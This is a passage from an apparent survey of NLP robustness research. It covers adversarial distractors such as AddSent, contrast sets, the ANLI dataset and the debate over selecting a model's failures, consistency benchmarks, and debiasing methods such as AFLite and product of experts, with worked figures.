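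Doan and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B prompts with three statements, only one of them relevant, and it answered correctly 98.9% of the time. Adding or removing "not" in the relevant statement shifted its preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as the same change in an irrelevant one. This is good evidence that the model used the negation and did not merely react to the presence of "not". However, the test sentences were very short, with proper names and no words such as "few" or "every".

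*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy depending on whether a prompt expresses the same negation with a prefix, such as "un-", or with "not". *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on inferences from general statements that allow exceptions. Models with more than 90% overall accuracy mostly handled negation well, but GPT-4o scored at or below chance on three of the negation patterns when prompted without examples.

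Even a very simple test occasionally reveals a mistake. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested whether language models recognize that a mathematical statement entails itself. One model got one of 180 pairs wrong, answering "neutral" when both sentences were "We do not include any guiding examples."

Some newer errors come from drawing too few conclusions, whereas models in 2018 accepted almost any hypothesis that resembled the premise. *When Corrective Hints Hurt* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on yes, no or unknown questions about formal collections of facts and rules. In 99 of its 101 errors, GPT-5.4 answered "unknown" although the rules implied "no". All 99 involved either comparing a stated value with a numerical threshold, much as in Naik and colleagues' number test, or recognising that two categories exclude each other, much as in Glockner and colleagues' word pairs. Three other recent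 models did not show this pattern, but they answered at most 38 questions each, under different settings.

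## Adversarial evaluation and minimal edits

Every item in a stress test contains the same difficulty, whether or not it causes a particular model to fail. In adversarial evaluation, researchers instead look for inputs that models get wrong but people still answer correctly. The methods differ in whether and how they change the text and the correct answer, so they can reveal different errors.

| Method | Text | Correct answer | Error to look for |
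|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors, rewrites and triggers | An existing item with a change | Stays the same | The model changes its answer |
| Contrast sets | An existing item with a small edit | Usually changes | The model keeps its answer |
| Writing against a model | A new item | Set in advance or chosen by the writer | Any error that other people confirm |

Contrast sets are in this group because they test for the same reliance on cues from the opposite direction. They are not strictly adversarial, because the people who write them don't consult a model while editing.

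### Adding a sentence that changes nothing

Changing one word of a passage can change its meaning, so automatic rewriting is risky. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, left the SQuAD passages as they were and added one sentence at the end. The sentence resembles the question but doesn't answer it. One question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?", and the passage says that John Elway won that game at 38. The main method, AddSent, has four steps. Jia and Liang print only the finished sentence for this question, but their rules imply roughly these stages:

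1. A program replaces nouns and adjectives in the question with opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "38" becomes "37", and "Super Bowl XXXIII" becomes "Champ Bowl XXXIV".
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list. For a person, this is "Jeff Dean".
3. About 50 grammatical rules turn the changed question and the fake answer into a statement, here that Jeff Dean was the quarterback who was 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV.
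4. Five crowd workers each correct the language of the statement, and three others reject versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the real answer.

The result was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A worker had evidently turned the age into a jersey number. AddSent then tries all the approved sentences on the model under test and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. BiDAF, a neural network from 2016, changed its answer from the correct "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean".

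Jia and Liang also tried three variants. The table gives average F1 scores for the four models that they tested with all of them.

| Version | Added text | Does the method query the model? | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | | 75.7 |
| AddSent | The most harmful of up to five approved sentences | Yes | 31.3 |
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence, picked at random | No | 43.4 |
| AddAny | Ten words, including words from the question, in any order | Yes, many times | 6.7 |
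| AddCommon | Ten common words in any order | Yes, many times | 46.1 |

AddAny starts with random words and keeps replacing them with words that lower the model's expected score. The resulting word lists are gibberish and mostly exploit the quirks of one model. Lists that reduced a single BiDAF network to an F1 of 4.8 left another network, Match-LSTM, at 58.4. The AddSent sentences chosen to fool the same BiDAF network reduced Match-LSTM to 32.7, so they exploit a weakness the two models share.

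AddSent also lowered the scores of people, from 92.6 to 79.5. Jia and Liang attribute much of this to ordinary slips, because AddSent counts only the worst result from up to five versions. If people answered each version correctly 92.6% of the time and their slips were independent, they would get all five right only

0.926⁵ ≈ 68%

of the time, even if the added sentences had no effect on them. AddOneSent is therefore the fairer comparison. People lost 3.4 points on it, while the sixteen published models that Jia and Liang tested fell from an average of 75.4 to 46.6. When one of the four main models failed on AddSent, its answer came from the added sentence in 96.6% of cases, compared with 27.3% for people. A manual check of 100 failures found only one added sentence that could count as an answer to the question.

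Several details suggest that the models matched words between question and passage. The original passage repeated four consecutive words of the question in 41.5% of the cases where BiDAF stayed correct, but in only 21.0% of the cases where it failed. BiDAF also did better on short questions, where changing one word leaves little overlap between the question and the added sentence. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) examined 100 AddSent items with a method that estimates how much each word of the question contributes to a model's answer. Some attacks succeeded by changing a meaningful word that had little or no weight. In a question about a Super Bowl, for example, "Super" had little weight, which would explain why an added sentence about a "Champ Bowl" could mislead the model.

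Another possible explanation is that the models had never seen a passage with a misleading sentence at the end. Jia and Liang tested this by retraining BiDAF with uncorrected AddSent sentences in its training passages. Its score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distractor to the beginning of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the specific fake answers used in training, such as "Jeff Dean".

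Later models did better, but the problem persisted for years. The best of the sixteen models from 2017 had an F1 of 56.0 on AddOneSent. A baseline model in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) reached 71.0, still below the 89.2 that people had scored.

### Rewrites and triggers

An alternative is to reword the input without changing its meaning. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) cites 2018 work by Ribeiro and co-authors, who designed rules for such rewording that caused models to give wrong answers. If a question has only one correct answer and a model answers two equivalent versions differently, at least one of its answers is wrong. Such an error doesn't reveal which cue the model used, but a rule that causes errors on many questions narrows the search to the words it changes.

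The same trigger can be added to any input. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that Wallace and co-authors found "universal" changes in 2019 that force a particular error across a range of tasks. Because the same addition works on many texts, the error can't depend on what each text means. A trigger is therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut than a distractor chosen for a single passage, although text containing a trigger may not resemble anything a person would write.

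### Changing the answer with a small edit

Distractors reveal models that change their answer when they shouldn't. Models that rely on a cue can also make the opposite mistake and keep their answer after a small edit has made it wrong. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes testing for this with contrast sets, groups of slightly edited versions of one test item. The edits usually change the correct answer but keep most of the wording, including any cues.

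One of their items describes a woman's former lover, Tom, as "a dissolute alcoholic" and asks whether he is likely to drink every other night. In the edited version, Tom "keeps very healthy habits", so the answer that was likely becomes unlikely. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten SNLI premises work in the same way.

Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who designed a dataset write its contrast sets, because they know best what it should test. The designers first list the phenomena that matter for the dataset, then sample test items and edit them to target those phenomena. They shouldn't look at a model's output while editing, since this could bias the edits toward that model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits would take about 17 to 50 hours.

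The scoring is also different. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it answers every item in it correctly, including the original. Suppose a test has four sets, each with one original item and two edited ones, and three models answer as follows:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 3 of 3 right | 2 of 3 right | 1 of 3 right |
| Set 2 | 3 of 3 right | 2 of 3 right | 1 of 3 right |
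| Set 3 | 3 of 3 right | 2 of 3 right | 1 of 3 right |
| Set 4 | 0 of 3 right | 3 of 3 right | 1 of 3 right |
| **Accuracy, originals only** | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| **Accuracy, all items** | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| **Consistency** | 75% | 25% | 0% |

Model C relies entirely on cues that the edits leave in place, so it gets every original right and every edited item wrong. An ordinary test with only the originals would rank it above Model A. Models A and B have the same accuracy over all twelve items, but A gets every item in one set wrong, while B makes one mistake in each of three sets.

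Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. Five of these test reading or inferences from a short text, but none of the ten is a text-only NLI dataset. The table gives results on those five for strong models of the time. The scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, accuracy for BoolQ, and the share of exactly correct answers for ROPES and MC-TACO.

| Dataset | Original test set | Edited items | Consistency |
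|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (numbers in a passage) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| Quoref (who or what an expression refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9% |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0% |

Low consistency partly follows from the strictness of the score. Each set for ROPES has one original and one edited item. If the model's successes on the two were independent, it would get both right in

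0.477 × 0.325 ≈ 16%

of the sets, close to the reported 17.6%. BoolQ has nearly five edited items per set, and the same calculation gives only about 17%, far below the actual 59.0%. The model's mistakes on BoolQ were evidently concentrated in certain sets. Consistency scores are therefore hard to compare across datasets with sets of different sizes.

A model's drop in accuracy from original to edited items is easier to interpret if the edits don't make the items harder. To check this, team members answered at least 100 original items and as many edited ones from four of the datasets, skipping any they had edited themselves. Their scores fell by 3.0 points on ROPES, compared with 15.2 for the model. On Quoref, their scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so part of the model's drop there may come from the edited items being harder or less clear.

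There was no such check for DROP, where some edits deliberately added a reasoning step. The model scored 67.5 on items with an extra step but only 47.3 on items where the order of events had changed. DROP's questions about order usually mention events in the same sequence as the passage, so a model that relied on this cue would be expected to score low on the reordered items.

Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model gets some case near the original item wrong, but success on a few edits doesn't show that it would handle others. The edits also depend on what the designers think of, so a cue they never suspected may go untested.

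### Writing examples until a model fails

Crowd workers can find weaknesses that nobody has listed in advance if they see how a model labels what they write. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this method to build the ANLI dataset. A worker received a short passage as the premise and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label. The model then labelled the pair, and the worker saw its probability for each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement.

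One premise defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The worker's hypothesis was "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model predicted entailment, but the correct label is contradiction. Nearly all the words in the hypothesis appear in the premise, so the error resembles those on HANS, although the worker was free to choose any approach.

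Nie and colleagues repeated the procedure three times. After each round, they added the new data to the training set, trained a stronger model and used it as the next opponent. In rounds 2 and 3, the opponent was a group of RoBERTa models that differed only in their random starting points. The test sets contain only the opponent's confirmed errors. The last four rows of the table show accuracy for models trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, a fact-checking dataset and all of ANLI's training data. Random guessing would give 33% accuracy.

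| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, with more training data |
| Source of premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speeches and others |
| Hypotheses that fooled the opponent, confirmed | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
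| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

The target models became harder to fool, and the remaining examples became harder for all three models. The confirmed error rate was slightly higher in round 3 than in round 2 because round 3 added new kinds of text. On Wikipedia premises alone, the rate fell further, to 6.9%.

Nie and colleagues describe the hypothesis-only scores in the last row as poor, but they are about 10 to 16 points above chance. In rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa gained less than three points from seeing the premise, which Nie and colleagues take as a sign of how difficult the items are. It also means that writing against a model did not produce hypotheses free of cues. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33% on ANLI, so the cues from the older datasets no longer worked. The selection should have this effect, because an opponent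 that had learned those cues would usually have labelled items sharing them correctly, and those items would then have been kept out of the test set. The remaining cues must be new ones, learnable from ANLI's own training data.

Kiela and colleagues report that GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, scored barely above chance on ANLI, and that the best models in 2021 still reached only about 50% on rounds 2 and 3. These scores are for models from 2019 to 2021 and don't show how well current models would do.

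### The case against selecting a model's failures

A test made of one model's errors is biased against that model, so the choice of model can change the ranking. Suppose Model A gets 900 of 1,000 items right, Model B gets 800 right, and they share 50 errors. If a researcher keeps only A's 100 errors, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. If the researcher keeps only B's 200 errors instead, A scores 75% and B scores 0%.

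Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that building a benchmark from items an opponent model gets wrong gives researchers the wrong incentive. A new model can top such a benchmark by making fewer errors than the opponent or by making different ones, since items that only the new model gets wrong never enter the test, so it could be "different without being better". Bowman and Dahl also object that the selection removes items testing skills the opponent has mastered. If the opponent never fails on negation, the test will contain no items that depend on it, and a model that can't handle negation will lose no points.

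ANLI shows signs of both effects. RoBERTa, the target model in rounds 2 and 3, was ahead of XLNet by 6.2 points on round 1 and 1.4 points on MultiNLI's matched data, but behind it by 1.8 points on round 2 and 3.9 points on round 3. With 1,000 to 1,200 test items per round, each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the individual reversals are uncertain, but both are in the direction we would expect if the criticism is correct.

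The content of the items also shifted. Nie and colleagues labelled 500 items from each round and found that the share involving numbers or quantities fell from 38% in round 1 to 32% in round 2 and 10% in round 3 (17% according to their running text). *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) explains that a model trained on one round's numerical items should become better at them, so fewer will fool it in the next round. The wider range of texts in round 3 may also have contributed.

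Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the criticism on a larger scale with adversarial filtering, where a program removes the items that are easy for a chosen model instead of asking people to write hard ones. They filtered the validation sets of SNLI, MultiNLI and two other benchmarks with each of 18 models in turn, then scored all 18 models on what was left. They found three problems:

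- **Unstable rankings.** The order of the models depended on which model had filtered the data. After filtering by the strongest models, scores on SNLI and MultiNLI lay within a narrow range of about 35% to 45%, where a few items can change the order.
- **A penalty for the filtering model.** Models other than the weakest fell several places when the same pretrained model had done the filtering, and none rose.
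- **Doubtful labels.** Stronger filters left more items on which annotators had disagreed. Some of these may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled.

The narrow range partly explains the unstable rankings, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. If all models are close to guessing on the remaining items, their order will be mostly random. But chance can't explain why models did worse specifically on the data they had been used to filter.

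There is less evidence about examples people write to fool a model than about examples filtered by a program. Phang and colleagues also took models trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on ANLI. In rounds 2 and 3, most scored near chance and RoBERTa scored clearly below it, while the largest versions of a newer model, DeBERTa, did better. Results were broadly similar on AdversarialQA, for which people wrote SQuAD-style questions to fool BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues draw no strong conclusion about these datasets because only two of the 18 models had served as opponents in them.

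### The defence

Kiela and colleagues, who include several of ANLI's creators, defend the method in their paper on Dynabench, a website where people write examples meant to fool current models. They argue that worst-case performance is more interesting than average performance on ordinary test data, because systems in critical use must also handle unusual input. But they acknowledge many of the risks and propose remedies.

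They suggest using several models with different architectures as opponents, so that the test doesn't depend on one model. For a fourth round of NLI data, they used two. To preserve skills from earlier rounds, they recommend scoring models on all rounds and on good conventional test sets. They compare this to software testing, where developers keep old tests when they add new ones. They concede that no group of current models can represent all future ones, but consider a group that is good at the task a reasonable approximation.

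Kiela and colleagues also concede that the method is expensive. An ANLI item cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for a checked item in SNLI and $0.64 in MultiNLI. The cost rises as models improve, because more attempts fail. They consider the method good value if the benchmark lasts longer.

Scoring models on conventional test sets as well answers the objection about lost skills fairly directly. Using more varied models as adversaries reduces the unfair penalty but doesn't remove it, because a test built from two models' errors still gives a third an advantage over both. An ensemble doesn't help much if its members are alike, as ANLI's RoBERTa models were. Bowman and Dahl suggest another solution, a competition in which people try to fool each of several systems and researchers compare how hard each is to fool. Each system would then be tested on examples written to fool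 it, so none would benefit from examples selected against another.

This dispute is about using the items to rank models. A confirmed error in ANLI still shows that the opponent model got that item wrong, regardless of how other models would have done on it.

### Natural edits in reading comprehension

Deliberate attacks may also have little to do with the changes that models encounter in practice. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, tested models on real edits instead. For nine benchmarks, they took other versions of the passages from Wikipedia's edit history, as in their study of familiar passages.

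On SQuAD, these edits lowered scores far less than distractors did. For 16 models from the BERT family and its successors, F1 fell by at most 1.0% of its original value. On SQuAD 2.0, it fell by at most 1.5% overall and 3.1% on the answerable questions. Models lost more than half of their score in the AddSent experiments, but those models were older and the sentences were chosen to fool them, so the two results don't conflict.

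Wu and colleagues then examined 384 cases from SQuAD 2.0 in which an edit made at least one model's correct answer wrong, and compared them with 384 in which all models stayed correct. Human readers found no clear difference in the types of edit. Corrections and added detail could lead to errors, while vandalism sometimes led to correct answers. The location of the edit mattered more. Among answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the failures and 71.5% of the other cases. The models may have depended on the exact wording of that sentence, or some edits may have made it less clear. The edits hardly affected people, which favours the first explanation.

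Wu and colleagues also turned the failures into two challenge sets. They report that newer language models, which weren't used to select the passages, struggle on these sets too. These models include GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, which are no longer current. Their errors are evidence that the weakness isn't limited to BERT and related models. The challenge sets can't show how common the weakness is, because they contain only passages on which a model had already failed.

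### Consistency in the newest models

Current models rarely fail simple questions outright, so recent work measures how reliably they succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form groups of four, each with an original question and three variants. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout.

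The idea resembles consistency on a contrast set, but with repeated attempts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across both repeated attempts and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

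The top five models solved every group at least once when they had several attempts, so they had the necessary abilities but did not always use them successfully. This is a different finding from those on contrast sets, where a model might give the same wrong answer every time because of a cue. Much of the fall can also come from occasional random slips. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only

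0.97⁴ ≈ 89%

of the time. A low consistency score therefore doesn't by itself show that a model relies on a cue. For that, the errors would have to follow a pattern, such as failing whenever a particular detail changes.

The scores also don't measure how well models answer easy questions in general, because of how the questions were selected. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts and the failure would seem absurd to a person. This makes the questions harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be, even though the five models came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, in line with Kiela and colleagues' advice to use varied opponents.

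The benchmark covers much more than reading. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped far less on visual tasks than on text and symbolic ones. The 85.8% is therefore a poor estimate of the best models' consistency on questions about a written passage, which is probably higher.

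## Repairing the data or the model as a test of the diagnosis

When a model fails on a challenge set, researchers infer from the pattern of errors which cue it relied on. Repairing the data or the model tests that inference experimentally. If a cue in the training data caused the errors, reducing its influence during training should change the model's answers where the cue misleads and change little elsewhere. If the errors persist, either the diagnosis was wrong or the repair failed to reduce the cue's influence.

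A researcher can add training examples, remove some, or change how the model learns from the existing data. Most studies measure the effect with HANS, a test set where word overlap between premise and hypothesis gives the wrong answer for half of the pairs. A higher HANS score alone doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because many repairs also change the amount of data, its variety and the balance of labels.

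### Adding counterexamples

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) added training examples to test the two explanations discussed earlier for BERT's failures on HANS: that BERT lacks the necessary information about syntax, or that MultiNLI did not teach it to use this information. If BERT has the information but was not taught to use it, a few hundred examples of one construction should also improve its handling of others. If BERT lacks the information, it would have to learn each construction separately, from many more examples.

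The researchers wrote a program that swaps subject and object in MultiNLI sentences. For example, one pair had the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and the label "neutral". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training data and trained BERT 15 times on each version. The table compares the largest version with the average of the 100 ordinary runs described earlier.

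| Non-entailed pairs in HANS | Ordinary training | 1,215 swapped pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 28% | 73% |
| Subject and object exchanged | 19% | 100% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 41% | 89% |
| "The managers heard the secretary resigned" / "The managers heard the secretary" | 2% | 50% |

Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. As a control, Min and colleagues added pairs with shuffled words and random labels, but this brought no improvement, so additional data alone does not explain the result. BERT apparently had much of the relevant information already and needed training examples that required using it. Passive sentences were an exception. Accuracy on them reached only 13% with the swapped pairs and 1% with added passive examples, so BERT may have lacked the information needed for them.

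The 45-point gain overstates the improvement because accuracy fell on pairs where the overlap heuristic gives the right answer. In the best version, accuracy was about the same for both kinds of pair. If both ended near 73%, and the entailed pairs started near the 95% reported in the original HANS study, overall accuracy on lexical-overlap pairs rose from about 62% to 73%. Part of the gain therefore came from answering "entailment" less often. But a general reluctance to answer "entailment" would also have improved accuracy on the passives.

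People can also write counterexamples without having to name a cue. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had crowd workers rewrite either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs so that the label changed. About 1,670 original pairs and four rewritten versions of each gave them 8,300 pairs. Among the pairs with rewritten premises, every hypothesis occurs with two different labels, so a model that uses only the hypothesis can do little better than always choosing the most frequent label.

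| Training data | Original pairs | Rewritten premises | Rewritten hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 1,670 original and 6,600 rewritten pairs | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

The first two rows compare equal amounts of training data. Training on rewritten pairs raised accuracy by 20 points on rewritten premises, where cues in the hypothesis mislead most, but by 3.5 points on rewritten hypotheses. Training on 60 times as much ordinary data did not raise accuracy as much on rewritten premises, which is good evidence that the composition of the data mattered. However, the rewritten training and test pairs come from the same procedure, so the model may also have learned habits of the people who rewrote them.

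A hypothesis-only classifier was also less accurate after training on the combined data, at 44% compared with 69% for ordinary SNLI. The smaller training set may explain some of this drop. Without the original pairs, accuracy fell by another 11.6 points, to below the majority-class baseline.

### Deleting predictable examples

An obvious repair is to delete the examples that contain a cue, but this can reverse the cue instead of removing it. Gururangan and colleagues warned that if researchers delete every contradiction with "no" in the hypothesis, "no" becomes a cue for the other two labels. In the invented dataset used earlier to compare measures of association, 760 of the 1,000 hypotheses with "no" are contradictions. Deleting all 760 leaves 240 examples with "no", none of them contradictions. If the 240 are split evenly between the other labels, the researcher should instead keep 120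 contradictions, so that

p(contradiction | "no") = 120/360 = 1/3.

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, show how serious the problem can be. They trained a classifier that ignores word order, deleted every SNLI example it got right, and trained three models on the rest. BERT's accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 90.8% to 35.8%. ESIM scored 22.2% and DAM 27.1%, both below the 33% expected from guessing, so these two had evidently learned to associate some cues with the wrong labels.

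The same happened when they deleted examples from MultiNLI and tested BERT on HANS. On lexical-overlap pairs, its F1 score was 5.4 for entailments and 66.4 for non-entailments. A model that always answers "non-entailment" would get 0 and 66.7. Reporting only the non-entailed pairs, as many studies do, would have made this look like a success.

#### AFLite

Adversarial filtering deletes examples more gradually. In its original form, from Zellers and co-authors (2018), a program generates wrong answer options until a model can no longer tell them from the right one. This requires a task with answer options and a new round of expensive training at each step. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a cheaper method, AFLite, that works on existing datasets. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI:

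1. Train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the data and set that tenth aside. Use the trained model to convert each remaining example into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. Split the remaining examples at random into a training part and a test part, many times. For each split, train a simple linear classifier on the embeddings and test it.
3. Give each example a predictability score, the number of correct predictions divided by the number of times it was in a test part.
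4. Delete a fixed number of the examples with the highest scores, provided these exceed a threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until too few examples exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

An example that is in the test part eight times and is classified correctly seven times scores 0.875. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), a study of questions about the order of events, used 20 classifiers and deleted examples that scored above 0.8. Repeating the process matters because the classifiers are trained from scratch each time, so once a word no longer predicts a label, they can't use it to classify the remaining examples.

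Le Bras and colleagues first tried AFLite on artificial data in which they had planted a cue in 75% of the examples, and it removed most of those examples. On SNLI, where nobody knows all the cues, they filtered both the training and the test data.

| | Original SNLI | Random subset for training | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 550,000 | 92,000 | 92,000 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
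| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

On MultiNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.2%. On QNLI, a version of SQuAD in which a model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, it fell from 93.7% to 77.7%.

The 30-point drop on SNLI is a poor measure of how much cues had contributed to the original scores, although Le Bras and colleagues take it as a sign that those scores were inflated. The embeddings come from a RoBERTa model trained on the same task with both sentences, so a linear classifier using them can benefit from anything RoBERTa has learned, including real inference. AFLite then deletes the examples that RoBERTa handles best, whatever the reason. Human scores also fell by 10 points, so the remaining examples are harder or more debatable. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may delete examples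 that are simply easy.

Testing the model on data that AFLite did not filter avoids some of these problems. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs in HANS after training on a less heavily filtered version of SNLI.

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI (550,000 pairs) | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random subset (182,000 pairs) | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
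| After AFLite (182,000 pairs) | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

On the stress tests by Naik and colleagues, training on the filtered data instead of all of SNLI changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points. This is the expected pattern if easy examples had taught the model to rely on overlap. The evidence would be more convincing with results for the entailed pairs, which would show whether the model had merely become less likely to answer "entailment".

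#### Filtering by named features

AFLite does not show which cues it has removed. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, filter with an explicit list of features: words, pairs of words, hypothesis length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model. Their program builds a new dataset in batches, and before each batch it uses the z-statistic described earlier to find the features most strongly associated with each label in the data accepted so far. It then rejects any new pair that combines one of these features with its associated label. For example, it rejects contradictions containing "no" only while "no" predicts contradiction, which should keep "no" from becoming a cue against contradiction.

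The researchers also trained GPT-2 to write new NLI pairs. The filter rejected about 85% of its output for SNLI because GPT-2 had learned the cues too, so they trained it further to avoid them. Training BERT on the filtered SNLI and the new pairs raised its accuracy on SNLI's hard subset from 80.3% to 82.8%, but lowered its accuracy on the whole test set from 90.5% to 88.1%.

The repaired dataset has about 928,000 pairs, compared with 549,000 in the original, so some of the gain could come from more data. But training on a version that kept all of SNLI, with 1.14 million pairs, produced a smaller gain on the hard subset, to 81.8%. Removing examples with cues therefore seems to have helped as well.

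A filter like this can't aim for perfect balance because, as Schwartz and Stanovsky argued, balancing ever larger combinations of words eventually leaves nothing to learn. Word overlap and negation can both matter for inference, although Wu and colleagues describe their features as unrelated to the task. Some of the 2.4 points lost on the full test set may therefore reflect useful information that the filter removed.

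### Changing how the model learns

Other repairs keep all the examples and reduce the influence of those that a cue can solve. They begin with a bias model, a deliberately limited model trained on features such as word overlap or the hypothesis alone. In the most common method, the product of experts, the main model trains together with this bias model, which no longer changes. If p is the main model's probability for each label and b the bias model's, the combined prediction is

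p̂ = softmax(log p + log b).

The program multiplies the main model's and the bias model's probabilities for each label, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Training adjusts only the main model to improve the combined prediction. Afterwards, the researcher discards the bias model and tests the main model alone.

Consider a contradiction with the hypothesis "Nobody is outside". Suppose that the main model currently gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The bias model has learned that "nobody" indicates contradiction, and gives 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. The combined probability of contradiction is

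(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.36/0.39 ≈ 0.92.

The gradient with respect to the main model's score for the correct label has size 1 minus the predicted probability of that label. This is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 in ordinary training but 1 − 0.92 = 0.08 with the product, so the main model learns much less from this example. If the bias model were completely certain, the gradient would be zero.

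A simpler method, reweighting, multiplies the ordinary gradient by 1 − b, where b is the bias model's probability for the correct label.

| What the bias model predicts | b for the correct label | Ordinary training | Product | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, with confidence | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| All labels equally likely | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Entailment, with confidence (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

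#### Planted cues

In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) tested these methods on MultiNLI by adding a cue to the start of each hypothesis, a number that matched the label 80% of the time in training and was random in the test. An ordinary model reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for one trained with random numbers. The product of experts raised accuracy to 76.3% and reweighting raised it to 75.4%. Because the researchers knew the cause of the loss, this is clear evidence that the methods can reduce the effect of a cue.

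Reweighting worked poorly when the number almost never matched the label and so only ruled out one answer. The bias model then gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 for nearly every example, so the weights were almost equal. Accuracy rose only from 68.1% to 70.4%, compared with 77.3% for the product.

The product can also overcorrect. Its justification assumes that, among examples with the same label, the cue is independent of the rest of the input. When Clark and colleagues added a second token that showed whether the cue was reliable, the main model learned to work against the cue. It gave the label suggested by the cue an average probability of 22.5%, although the cue was random in the test and an unbiased model would give 33%. They therefore developed a version called learned-mixin, in which the model learns how far to trust the bias model on each example:

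p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b).

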